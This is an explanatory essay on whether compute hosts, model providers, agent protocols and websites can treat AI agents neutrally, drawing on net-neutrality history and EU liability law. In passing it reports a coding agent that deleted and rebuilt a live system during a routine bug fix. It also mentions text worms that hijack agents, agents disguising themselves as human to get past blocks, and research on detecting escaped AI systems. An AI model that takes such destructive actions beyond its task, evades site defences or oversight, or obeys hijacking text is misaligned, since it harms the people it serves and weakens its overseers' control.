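# Can infrastructure for autonomous AI agents be neutral?

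## What would neutral infrastructure for AI agents be?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world, such as buying goods or running code, with limited supervision. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it the task. It typically depends on things the principal does not own: rented computers, AI models accessed over the internet, protocols (shared formats for messages between programs) and other people's websites. The companies and foundations that provide these are infrastructure providers, and several of them describe what they supply as neutral. The word has long been used in debates about networks, where network neutrality means that internet carriers should not favour some traffic over the rest. Its meaning for agents is less settled, partly because even a small task can depend on many providers.

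### One errand and who can stop it

OpenAI, Meta, Google and others offer agents for small errands such as reserving a table, tidying an inbox or buying shoes, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). For example, a man might ask an agent to find running shoes in his size for under $100 and buy them while he is asleep.

The agent runs on a machine that the man rents by the hour from a cloud company. That company is a compute host, a term that covers anyone who rents out the machines or the model access on which agents run. It holds his name and card number. It can record which internet addresses the machine contacts and when, though encryption usually hides the content of the traffic. It can slow the machine down. It can also close the account, which would stop the agent from buying the shoes. Chan, Wei and colleagues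 (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that many compute providers already monitor the AI systems they run, but may not be able to see what an agent goes on to do to others. If the man ran everything on his own computer, no intermediary could monitor the agent.

At each step, the program sends a language model the instruction, the results so far and a list of available tools, and the model chooses the next action, such as opening a page, picking size 43 or paying. The model provider, which is also a compute host, therefore repeatedly receives nearly the whole errand in readable text. It can keep or delete that text, cap the requests per minute, decline the task, or cut the customer off.

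Then the agent has to reach a shop. A shop that has prepared for agents runs a small server program that offers tools, such as a stock search or an order form, in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes it as the most widely used protocol for agents. Before MCP, each pairing of an agent with a tool might need its own connection method. A protocol is only a specification and cannot log or refuse anything. But the agent may have to find the shop's server in a registry, send its messages through a gateway that checks and forwards them, and present credentials that somebody issued. Whoever runs those services is a protocol operator and can record, slow or turn away agents much as a host can.

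If the shop has no such server, the agent opens the ordinary pages in a browser and clicks through them as a person would. The shop, or a security firm that it pays, looks for signs of automation. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, list the usual ones: the text that identifies the browser, the reputation of its internet address, traces of a browser running without a screen, and requests that arrive faster than a human could make them. Many sites also publish a file named robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors they do not want, but compliance is voluntary. A shop that spots an agent can block it or give it worse service, and Pattison and colleagues write that platforms often do so in secret. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, gives three explanations for a blocked agent,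 which the man waiting for his shoes cannot tell apart: a security measure may have caught it, the site may have mistaken it for a scraper (a program that copies content in bulk), or the company may have decided to keep it out.

Some companies block agents deliberately. In September 2026, Amazon barred Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site and called the agent a safety risk (Fielding, 2026, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). TechSpot reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too (*Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

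The errand therefore crosses three layers: compute (machines and model access), protocols, and the websites and agent platforms where agents act. An agent platform is a service where developers publish agents, or where agents meet or trade with one another. The websites include ordinary shops, although a shop is the other party to the sale and so is not infrastructure in quite the way a host is. A shopping agent that cannot use Amazon is much less useful, and a shop faces the same choices about agents as the operators of the other layers.

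Four of those choices recur at every layer. Logging is the choice of what to record, how long to keep it and who may look at it. Removal covers refusing an agent at the start and cutting it off later. A rate limit caps how many requests a user or agent may make in a given time. Jurisdiction is the choice of where to incorporate and where to put the machines, which determines whose courts can order the provider to hand over logs or remove a customer. A provider cannot avoid making these choices. For example, keeping no logs is also a logging policy, and it suits some principals better than others.

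### Three meanings of "neutral"

A provider that claims to take no side could mean that it applies the same rules to every agent, whoever made or owns it (*equal treatment*). It could also mean that it takes no action based on what an agent does (*indifference to conduct*), or that its rules leave no class of agents or principals better off than another (*neutral effect*).

A rule can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a host bans every agent that sends spam, and applies the ban to a large company's agent and a student's agent on the same evidence. The host treats agents equally, but it is not indifferent to conduct, because it inspects what agents send and acts on what it finds. Whether the ban has a neutral effect depends on facts outside the rule. A firm with many existing customers will hardly notice it, but a new firm that has to write to strangers to find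 customers may find that the host's definition of spam covers most of its marketing.

Dropping the ban does not make the effect neutral either. Suppose a second host ignores everything its customers' agents send. Its internet addresses get a bad reputation, and shops that screen by reputation start turning away every agent that uses them, even one that is only trying to buy shoes. The host's indifference to conduct then harms its honest customers. A host could also ignore conduct and still treat agents unequally, for example by reserving its fastest machines for its own.

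In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan defines neutrality as the extent to which infrastructure works well for all agents. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree. Chan distinguishes it from reach, because a protocol that every agent can use might still be faster for some of them. He gives three examples of favouritism. A digital service with a dedicated interface for agents could set higher rate limits for the ones it prefers. Anti-bot systems could secretly exempt certain agents. A communication protocol could prioritise messages from particular agents.

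Taken literally, "works well for all agents" is a standard about results, so it is closest to neutral effect. The examples, though, are all breaches of equal treatment. Chan also cannot mean indifference to conduct, because he expects websites to need ways to tell legitimate agent activity from malicious activity, and he suggests that platforms could block agents that do not identify themselves properly. Presumably, the infrastructure does not have to work well for an agent that sends spam.

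He also doesn't think favouritism is always bad. He worries about competition among agent developers, especially where the infrastructure provider builds its own agents or receives benefits from particular agent companies. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that this was happening, and he thought governments should only monitor it for now, for instance by having consumer protection agencies test new agents and infrastructure. Such monitoring would pick up events like Amazon's ban on Muse, though the ban is not obviously favouritism. A shop that turns away Meta, Google and OpenAI alike treats outsiders equally, so the remaining question is how it treats any agent of its own.

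*Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020) is by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, which is a blockchain, or shared ledger that many computers maintain. Buterin writes about mechanisms, which combine an algorithm with incentives to turn many people's inputs into a decision they care about. He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see, from its design alone, that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. A rule that pays a fixed sum to whoever adds the next block to the ledger is credibly neutral, but a rule that pays Bob 1,000 coins for his good work on the code is not, even if Bob deserves the money. Likewise, a site's rule for hiding posts is credibly neutral if it hides any post that five people flag, but not if a moderation team decides which opinions count as prejudiced.

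Buterin offers four design rules. Designers should not write particular people or outcomes into the mechanism. They should publish it and let anyone verify that it runs as published. They should keep it simple, because a designer with fifty interacting parameters can probably find a setting that produces any result he likes. They should also change it rarely, because every change is a new opportunity to help friends and hurt enemies.

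The most important requirement for agents is that fairness be visible. Buterin argues that a mechanism must be fair and that participants must also see that it is fair, and see that the others see it, or they cannot be sure that the others will not abandon it the next day. Chan's secret exemption from bot screening clearly fails this test. So does a host that treats every customer alike but keeps its grounds for removal secret, though it may have a decent reason to do so, since spammers who know the threshold know exactly how much they can send. Buterin concedes that it will be difficult to keep rules both open and resistant to attack.

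A ban on spam can come close to his standard. He accepts rules like "Any agent that five recipients report loses its account", but a competitor with five fake accounts could use this one to get any agent removed. The host could prevent that by linking each report to a legally responsible person, though this would reduce privacy. Linking an agent to such a person is called identity binding. The proposed Ethereum standard *ERC-8004* takes a related approach to trust among agents. It uses blockchain registries for their identity, reputation and validation, so that parties with no prior relationship can find and choose one another's agents.

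Credible neutrality does not guarantee neutral effects, as Buterin acknowledges. "Neutrality is never total," he writes. For example, the fixed reward for adding a block favours people with access to hardware and cheap electricity. He also warns against refusing to do anything that cannot be done with complete neutrality, because that means solving only the problems for which neutral mechanisms are easy to build and leaving people with other problems without help.

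### Infrastructure that exists to influence agents

The usual meaning of "agent infrastructure" comes from a paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues, who use it for technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that are designed to shape how agents interact with their surroundings. They compare it to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which act on all drivers from outside, whereas changing the agent is like training a driver. They sort this infrastructure by three functions.

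*Attribution* ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. On the shoe errand, identity binding would let the shop or a court establish who is responsible for the order. A certificate could provide assurance that the agent has no authority to spend more than $100. The agent could present the certificate at checkout as part of its agent ID, a unique identifier for that running instance of the agent.

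*Interaction* covers how agents deal with websites, people and each other. The shop might open an agent channel, a separate entrance for automated traffic. An oversight layer could wake the man up before the agent pays. Interaction also includes commitment devices such as escrow, which would hold his money until the shoes arrive, and protocols for messages between agents.

*Response* is for when things go wrong. If the agent orders forty pairs, an incident report tells somebody, and a rollback cancels the order.

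Much of this infrastructure cannot be indifferent to agents' conduct, because its purpose is to change what agents do or repair what they have done. A rollback service, for example, has to track agents' actions in order to undo them. Chan and colleagues see restrictions on an agent's interactions as a way to limit the harm it can do. They also imagine certificates that warn others away from agents without certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites that lack encryption. Equal treatment is still a question for every item on the list. Chan and colleagues note that an ID system might not recognise IDs from a competitor's system, and that a dominant company could benefit by shutting out rivals this way.

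Their definition leaves out the systems an agent needs to run, such as cloud compute and memory. That boundary is reasonable for a research agenda about new protocols but wrong for a discussion of neutrality, because the man's compute host could have ended the errand before IDs or rollbacks mattered. Chan and colleagues mention that an auditor might check whether a cloud provider runs only agents that have passed certain safety standards. A host with that policy would decide which agents can run on its machines, which is more power than most protocol operators have.

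### The claim and the reasons for it

Providers rarely specify which kind of neutrality they are offering. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced that MCP and two other projects would move to a new Agentic AI Foundation, which it described as "neutral" and "open" (Linux Foundation, 2025). In the same announcement, an Amazon executive used the term "vendor-neutral". This is a promise that no single company controls the standard, and it implies little about what happens to an agent that misbehaves. The new foundation's eight top-tier members include Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the web security company Cloudflare, so the neutral protocol's sponsors include large compute hosts, model providers and a company that protects websites.

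The full claim to test is that an infrastructure provider can serve every agent on the same terms, take no side in what agents do, and leave nobody better placed than anybody else. Doing all three is a lot to ask, but there are serious reasons to want it.

One is open entry. Pattison and colleagues argue that a person who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, because the agent is only exercising a right the person already has. This could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent should inherit its user's presumption of access, "no more, no less". Developers also have an interest in open entry. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Cloudflare's chief technology officer praised open standards for letting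 anyone build agents without fear of being locked in to one supplier.

This argument supports equal treatment well but gives little support for ignoring conduct. A shop can turn away a person who shouts at the staff, and an agent that inherits that person's access presumably inherits the same risk. Pattison and colleagues accept restrictions that address concrete harms by the least restrictive means. The comparison is also imperfect because one person can send out a thousand agents at once. *Towards an Agent-First Web* addresses this by having agents declare whom they represent, for what purpose and at what scale, which already gives the site grounds for treating them differently.

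Predictability is another reason. A developer who builds a business on a protocol, or a principal who has an agent do his shopping, needs some confidence that the rules will not change to his disadvantage next month. Leaving is hard, because, as Chan and colleagues note, whoever abandons a common protocol may lose important traffic and gains little until enough others have moved as well. Buterin's advice to publish rules and seldom change them addresses this worry. But predictability puts few limits on what the rules contain. For example, a strict ban on spam that has not changed in five years is more predictable than a vague promise of openness.

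Other arguments concern private power. Pattison and colleagues write that existing law, terms of service and practice give platforms and cloud security firms almost unlimited discretion to block agents. Bucknall and colleagues write that whoever defines a protocol's specification has considerable power over everyone who uses it, despite having no formal authority, and that a small number of people and companies currently hold that power over agent protocols. Buterin closes with the concern that software-run marketplaces will give power to their operators, or to whoever gains control of the operators.

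People who worry that a host could be pressured into removing agents have a reason to want it to disregard what agents do, not only to treat them equally. To remove agents for spamming, a host has to monitor what they send, and once it can monitor and remove them, a government or a large customer can press it to do so for other purposes. A host that has never built those tools is less able to comply. Permissionless compute, which anyone, including a program, can buy without an account or approval, is the most extreme version of this idea.

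If a provider is indifferent to what agents do, nobody can intervene when intervention is badly needed. Chan and colleagues describe worms made of text or images that hijack one agent and spread to others through its messages. They suggest that a service could contain such an outbreak by shutting down its agent channels while its human customers carry on. A service can do that only if somebody is watching what agents do and has the power to stop them. How indifferent people want a provider to be probably depends on how much they fear such worms compared with whoever holds that power.

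## What does the internet's history show about neutral carriers?

Internet carriers have faced demands for neutrality longer than providers of agent infrastructure have, so their record is an obvious source of evidence. The engineering argument that people usually cite for neutral networks predates those demands and is narrower in scope.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers how to divide jobs between a communication network and the programs at either end. It argues that if a job needs the knowledge and help of those programs, the network cannot do it completely. At most, the network can do part of the job to make things faster.

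Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. One half of the program reads the file from A's disk, the network carries it in packets (small blocks of data), and the other half writes it to B's disk. A disk may return wrong data, a bug may scramble the file during copying, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash. Even if the network checks every packet and resends the bad ones until its own errors are negligible, the other threats remain, so a careful program still needs its own check. It reads the finished copy back from B's disk, computes a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) and compares it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, it starts again. Because this check also catches network errors, a correct result no longer depends on a reliable network.

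One network at MIT checked packets on each hop between gateways, the machines that join local networks, so programmers assumed that their files were safe. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The errors corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to correct the files by hand from old listings.

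Some reliability inside the network is still worth having. If the network drops one message in a hundred, a file of *n* messages arrives complete with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% for 100 messages and under 1% for 500, so a program that could only resend the whole file would need about 150 attempts on average to deliver the 500-message file. Saltzer and colleagues treat the right amount of reliability in the network as an engineering trade-off.

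A carrier can leave every check to the ends of the network and still delay packets from a company its owner dislikes. It can also resend lost packets and treat everyone's traffic equally. A network's functions affect its neutrality indirectly, because a function added to a shared network also burdens programs that don't need it. Resending helps file transfers but harms phone calls, in which a late packet is worse than a missing one and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. A network designed around files would therefore favour file transfers. One that does little beyond delivery avoids many such choices, and its operator has less need to know which application sent a packet.

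The argument also depends on the users at both ends wanting the job done. Saltzer and colleagues mention an exception when they discuss encryption. Programs that need privacy should encrypt their own messages, but an operator who fears that a user will deliberately expose secrets may want the network to encrypt everything as well. Similarly, spammers will not filter their own spam, so the recipient or a company in between has to.

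### Wu's case for equal treatment

The legal scholar Tim Wu made neutrality itself the goal in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003), which treats the internet as a platform on which applications compete for users. Nobody can reliably predict which applications will be best, and a company that controls the platform will probably be biased towards its current way of doing business. If the company doesn't favour any application, users can decide which ones succeed.

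Carriers have some reason to want this too, since a connection that runs more applications is worth more to customers. Wu doubted they would act on it. In 2002 he surveyed the terms of the ten largest US cable operators and the six largest providers of internet access over phone lines. All ten cable operators banned commercial use of a home connection and restricted customers from running servers. Four restricted home networks, and one banned WiFi equipment. In 2001 Comcast had told a customer who wanted to use a virtual private network, the kind of encrypted connection people use to reach their office systems, to buy a $95-a-month package instead. Wu thought the carriers often had legitimate aims, such as charging businesses more or saving bandwidth. But the bans also hurt developers of new applications, and a carrier has little reason to consider that harm.

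He drafted a model law under which a carrier could restrict its customers only on one of six grounds:

- obeying the law or an official order
- preventing physical harm to the local network
- stopping users from interfering with one another, which covers neutral bandwidth limits and limits on mass unsolicited email, viruses, worms and attacks
- maintaining the quality of the service, for example by eliminating delay
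- preventing security breaches
- any other purpose that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, approves after weighing costs and benefits.

Online games, which used a lot of bandwidth, show how the law would work. A carrier could respond by blocking game sites or charging extra to unblock them. Wu would have the carrier limit bandwidth or sell it instead. A keen player would then pay for more capacity rather than for permission to play, and games would compete with other uses on the same terms.

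This means treating applications equally, and Wu does not extend it to ignoring conduct. He acknowledges that banning viruses departs from neutrality but thinks few people would object. His exceptions leave carriers real discretion, because somebody must decide which mass email is unsolicited and which traffic counts as an attack.

Wu does not think the internet has a neutral effect, because its basic protocol suits email better than voice or video. The protocol delivers packets as fast as it can but does not guarantee when they will arrive, and email can wait. Wu calls neutrality "finicky" because it depends on which things are supposed to be treated alike. "All men may vote" can look neutral until someone asks about women. Similarly, a website's rule that treats all human visitors alike may stop looking neutral when agents start to visit.

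### Can a design be free of values?

David Clark, who had helped formulate the end-to-end argument, challenged the idea of a neutral design a year before Wu's article. In *Tussle in Cyberspace*, Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002) argue that the internet's first builders and users shared a goal, but its later users do not. Rights holders want to stop music fans from swapping recordings, governments want to listen to conversations that people want to keep private, and carriers have to connect their networks to those of their competitors. Clark and colleagues call these continuing contests "tussles" and expect no final outcome.

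"Tussle in Cyberspace" argues that "there is no such thing as value-neutral design." One of its examples is the ban on running a server at home, which Wu also criticised. A customer can get round the ban with a tunnel, which wraps one kind of traffic inside another so that the carrier cannot recognise it. An engineer who designs a good tunnel shifts power from the carrier to the customer, and one who leaves tunnels out of the design helps the carrier.

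"Tussle in Cyberspace" advises engineers to design a playing field rather than the result. They should allow outcomes to differ from place to place, let the parties choose whom they deal with, and keep separate disputes apart. The paper gives domain names as an example of a failure to separate disputes. Because the same names identify machines and express trademarks, fights over trademarks spread into the system for finding computers. Email handled choice better, because users can select their own mail servers, perhaps to get a better spam filter.

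This defeats the claim that infrastructure can have a perfectly neutral effect, but it is a much weaker objection to equal treatment. One can accept that every design helps somebody and still object when a carrier slows down a competitor's video. Clark and colleagues say that keeping the network open to new applications is the most important goal, and they defend a preference for letting users choose. They also encourage engineers to look for parts of a system that are value-neutral. Their position is therefore close to Buterin's view that neutrality is never total. A carrier can promise to apply its rules evenly, but it cannot cite its network's design as proof that it has taken no side.

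They recognise that their alternative, choice, also has a weakness. It keeps carriers in check only if customers can leave, and they feared that the average American home would soon have just two broadband providers, the phone company and the cable company.

"Tussle in Cyberspace" warns that "peeking is irresistible" and that nobody can stop the machines carrying a packet from reading any information left readable in it. It recommends end-to-end encryption. A government with a monopoly carrier could then ban encrypted traffic, but it would have to do so openly. The paper also calls for better error reports, because ordinary users often cannot tell why a connection has failed. Someone whose agent fails to buy shoes and doesn't explain why has much the same problem.

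### What became of the American rules

The FCC tried several times to require equal treatment. In 2008 it ruled against Comcast for secretly degrading peer-to-peer applications, in which users' computers exchange files directly. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2010. The FCC then issued general rules. The same court rejected them in 2014 because the agency could impose such rules only on common carriers. These are businesses, like traditional phone companies, that the law requires to serve customers on nondiscriminatory terms.

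In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC classified broadband providers as common carriers. It reversed itself in 2018 under President Trump, and again in 2024 under President Biden. Courts had upheld the contradictory 2015 and 2018 decisions because the *Chevron* doctrine required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

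The FCC's last attempt to make broadband companies treat traffic equally ended on January 2, 2025, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided *In re MCP No. 185*. The case depended on two definitions. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, without changing it. An "information service" offers a capability to acquire, store, process or use information. Only a provider of telecommunications services can be a common carrier, and the court held that broadband companies provide only information services. It ruled on what the statute allowed the FCC to do, not on whether carriers ought to treat traffic equally.

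The full court declined to rehear the case in March, with no judge asking for a vote (Broadband Breakfast, *Sixth Circuit Denies Rehearing in Net Neutrality Challenge*, 2025). In July the FCC announced it would delete 41 defunct rules or requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Carr Eliminates Already Defunct Net Neutrality Regulations*, 2025). The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2025), which brought the published code into line with the court's decision, took effect on August 8. The same day, four public-interest groups said they would not appeal to the Supreme Court (Free Press, *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review of FCC Open Internet Rules*, 2025).

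The 2024 order never took effect, the law firm Perkins Coie notes, so customers will have noticed little change. The firm adds that some state laws, including California's, largely mirror the 2015 rules. California has told the federal government that it will accept $1.8 billion in broadband money but does not believe it must stop enforcing its law, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*. Carriers in parts of the United States therefore still have a legal duty to treat traffic equally.

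Even the 2015 rules did not require carriers to handle all traffic identically. They banned blocking lawful content, throttling it (deliberately slowing it down), and giving some traffic priority in return for payment. The bans on blocking and throttling had an exception for reasonable network management. A practice qualified if it had a mainly technical purpose and was tailored to that purpose, with allowance for the kind of network. For example, a mobile carrier might slow its heaviest users while a mast was overloaded, but it could not slow a competitor's video to sell more of its own. The exception is sensible, but an outsider who sees only a slow video cannot easily tell whether the carrier is managing congestion or holding back a competitor.

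*A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Niaki and colleagues, 2019) tested whether carriers treat traffic from different services equally. The researchers' phone app, Wehe, replayed recorded traffic from services such as YouTube and Netflix between a user's phone and their server. It then sent the same traffic with the bits inverted, which kept the size and timing the same but prevented the carrier's equipment from recognising the service. If the recognisable version was consistently slower, the carrier was probably slowing it because it recognised the service. Over a year, 126,249 users ran 1,045,413 tests on 2,735 providers in 183 countries and regions. By pooling the tests for each provider, the researchers identified unequal treatment by 30 providers in seven countries. This is a minimum, because they could not draw firm conclusions about providers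 that few people had tested.

US mobile carriers slowed video at all hours, which is hard to explain as a response to congestion. They also treated video services differently. AT&T, for instance, throttled YouTube and Netflix but not Amazon's Prime Video. Its equipment may have failed to recognise Amazon's traffic, but Amazon had the advantage either way. An auditor might detect similar differences in how a website treats agents by sending it the same requests with and without signs that an agent had made them. This would be one way to carry out the monitoring that Chan recommends.

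### Two organisations under pressure

Throttling is easy to miss. Cloudflare and ICANN, by contrast, had to respond to public demands that they cut someone off.

Cloudflare's network stands between websites and their visitors and absorbs attacks that try to overwhelm a site with traffic. The company had said for years that it was neutral about content, and its customers included the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. In August 2017, a man drove his car into people protesting against a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed Heather Heyer. The Daily Stormer mocked her. GoDaddy and Google, which register domain names, dropped the site, and on August 16 Cloudflare did too. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* (2017) that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. Prince told his staff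 that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and that nobody should have that power.

Losing Cloudflare can matter more than losing an ordinary supplier. Prince argued that anyone who publishes something unpopular may face attacks that only a large network can withstand. He wrote that some of the first demands to drop the Daily Stormer came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare's protection removed so that they could knock the site offline. In 2022 the company reported that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made many more attempts to have it drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own explanations. Days after that report, it blocked Kiwi Farms. The report supports the worry that one removal invites demands for others, but it is Cloudflare's own account, and the company had an interest in discouraging such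 demands.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a nonprofit that coordinates the top level of the domain name system, including the list of endings such as .com and .ru. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to help revoke the certificates that let browsers verify sites under them. He also asked it to shut down the root servers in Russia, which direct computers to the right part of the naming system.

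ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on March 2, saying that ICANN's job was to keep the internet working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. Global policies did not allow ICANN to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative, other organisations issued the certificates, and independent operators ran the root servers. Marby added that people need broad access to the internet to get reliable information.

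ICANN's mandate probably made it much easier for Marby to refuse, because he could say the decision was not his to make. But Cloudflare's terms let it close an account at its sole discretion, so keeping the Daily Stormer would have been Prince's own choice, and he would have had to defend it to customers and employees.

ICANN also risked more than Cloudflare because of its position in the network. Removing .ru would have affected hospitals and independent journalists as well as the Russian government, and it would have given Russia and other states a reason to build a rival naming system. ICANN's influence depends on nearly everyone using the same list of top-level domains, so complying could have greatly weakened it. Dropping one website posed no such threat to Cloudflare.

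Competition also pushed Cloudflare and ICANN in different directions. Cloudflare's customers can leave if they object to other sites it protects, which gives it more reason to drop those sites. Dropping a site is also easier to justify because the site can look for another protector, as the Daily Stormer did. ICANN has no comparable rival to which its critics, or Russia's domains, could move.

Still, a company with wide discretion can refuse. In March 2022 Cloudflare rejected calls to stop serving Russia, arguing that Russians needed more internet access. Its terms and its competitors had not kept it from dropping the Daily Stormer in 2017, so the breadth of the request probably mattered too. It is easier to defend service to a whole country than to one site that hardly anyone likes. A compute host pressed to remove a single notorious agent is in a position more like Cloudflare's in 2017.

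### Why agents are harder to carry

When a carrier drops a packet, the sending program may send it again, but people have always had to find a way around the carrier, as with the tunnels that Clark and colleagues describe. An agent can do some of this work itself during a task. If a shop blocks its first request, it may try another tool, slow down to look more human, or buy from another shop. A provider therefore has to consider how agents will respond to a rule as well as how the rule affects existing traffic.

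Unlike packets, AI agents could copy themselves. Computer worms already do, and Wu's model law lets carriers limit them, so copying is not a new reason for exceptions to neutrality. But a conventional worm mostly repeats what its author wrote, while an agent with access to an account and a budget could start more agents and give each a different task. If carriers treated every agent equally, they would then favour whoever ran the most. Carriers could avoid some of this problem by selling bandwidth by the household, regardless of how many programs each one runs.

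The end-to-end argument is also harder to apply to agents, because it is less clear where the ends are. Saltzer and colleagues warn that a receipt for a delivered message does not show that the recipient acted on it. Likewise, a gateway can confirm that an order reached the shop, but only the man can confirm that the shoes fit. He is asleep while the agent shops, and the agent's choices come from a model on a provider's computers, so the provider does part of the work that the argument assigns to the ends.

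A model provider also has to process the contents of what it receives. A carrier can deliver an encrypted packet by reading only the address, which is why Clark and colleagues could recommend encryption as the defence against peeking. But a model normally needs readable text. Its provider can promise not to store that text or act on it, but the customer has to trust that promise, whereas the sender of an encrypted packet doesn't have to trust the carrier to keep the contents private.

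## Can a company that hosts agents ignore what they do?

Unlike a model provider, a company that only rents out machines does not need to read its customers' text. It can start a machine, keep it running and bill for it without knowing what the customer's program is for. In ordinary business it could therefore ignore most of what agents do, but that becomes harder once somebody complains.

### What a host can see

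*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the records that hosts keep, based on the privacy policies of large and small companies and six interviews with commercial hosts. A host typically has the customer's name, card details and billing address, and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in. It knows which hardware the customer rented and for how long, because it charges for both. To maintain its machines, it measures their electricity use and the traffic between them, and some hosts also measure how hard each chip is working. Hosts do not usually see the customer's code or data, because they design their services so that staff cannot inspect or keep either.

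Some of these records are easier to fake than others. A customer can give a false name or log in through someone else's connection, but can hardly hide how much hardware they rented, because the host supplied it.

For the shoe errand, the host's records might show that a small machine ran for eleven minutes and contacted a model provider and four shops. A program that tried stolen card numbers at the same four shops could leave much the same record. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Such a deletion can look routine to a host, because customers delete machines every day and usage records do not show whether they meant to.

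Statistical analysis of the records can reveal somewhat more. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, that could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy using only hardware measurements. They warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high in practice. Suppose a host runs 100,000 agents, 100 of which are doing harm, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the harmful agents and 95% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful agents and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged agents would be harmful.

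These classifiers are also a poor fit for most agents. Heim and colleagues focus mainly on companies that train the most powerful models on tens of thousands of specialised AI chips, and suggest ignoring the vast majority of smaller jobs. A shopping agent that calls a model over the internet doesn't need AI chips itself.

To learn more, the host would have to inspect the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually offer an alternative. The customer's program would run in a sealed part of the hardware, which could confirm certain facts about the program, such as which model it uses, without revealing the rest. But the host still wouldn't know what the agent will do with that model.

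### Rented machines and rented models

If an agent calls a model company's service, that company's usage policy already governs the agent's conduct. The compute host sees only that a machine is sending traffic to a model provider and how much it sends.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect an AI system that had escaped human control. They concluded that traffic to model providers is the most reliable place to look, because advanced agents have to send each step of their reasoning through a small number of cloud companies. Unusual bills could provide further evidence. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed real case to test these ideas on.

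Their conclusion depends on agents needing a model company. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a customer can run both the agent and its model on rented machines with AI chips. No model company then reads the agent's text, and only the host's usage rules apply. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move onto their owners' machines. How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. In August 2026, OpenAI expected open-weight models to soon have hacking abilities comparable to its own models'.

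A host that ignores agents' conduct does not have a neutral effect. The model company still supervises a small business that uses its commercial model, but someone with the money and skill to run a model can avoid that supervision by renting different machines from the same host.

### How knowledge creates liability

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers intermediaries that serve people in the Union, wherever the companies are based. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act*, note that it keeps key ideas from an EU directive of 2000. One of these is to exempt intermediaries from liability for their customers' material on conditions that depend on the service. The relevant articles, which *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces, distinguish three services:

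- **Carrying** (the Act's term is "mere conduit") means transmitting information or providing access to a network. A carrier keeps its exemption if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change the contents. Knowing what it carries does not by itself end the exemption.
- **Caching** means keeping temporary copies so that material reaches later readers faster. Among other conditions, the company must promptly remove its copy once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
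- **Hosting** means storing information at a customer's request. A host keeps its exemption while it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. Once it has that knowledge, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. Against claims for damages, it also loses the exemption if it ignores facts that make the illegality apparent.

A compute host generally belongs in the hosting category. The Act's definition of illegal content covers information about illegal activities as well as forbidden words and pictures. Still, the legislators plainly had stored material in mind. "Disabling access" describes taking down a web page better than stopping a program that is attacking someone else's computer, so courts may have to decide how the rule applies to agents.

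Governments are not allowed to require intermediaries to monitor everything they store or to search for illegal activity, so a host can lawfully leave its customers' machines alone. But suppose a bank writes to say that a machine at one of the host's addresses tried 4,000 card numbers at 2:10 that morning, and attaches the records. The host can no longer ignore what the agent did, because stopping the machine and leaving it running are both decisions about the agent's conduct. If it leaves the machine running, it is knowingly serving a probable thief and may lose its exemption from liability. National law would then determine whether it owes anyone money.

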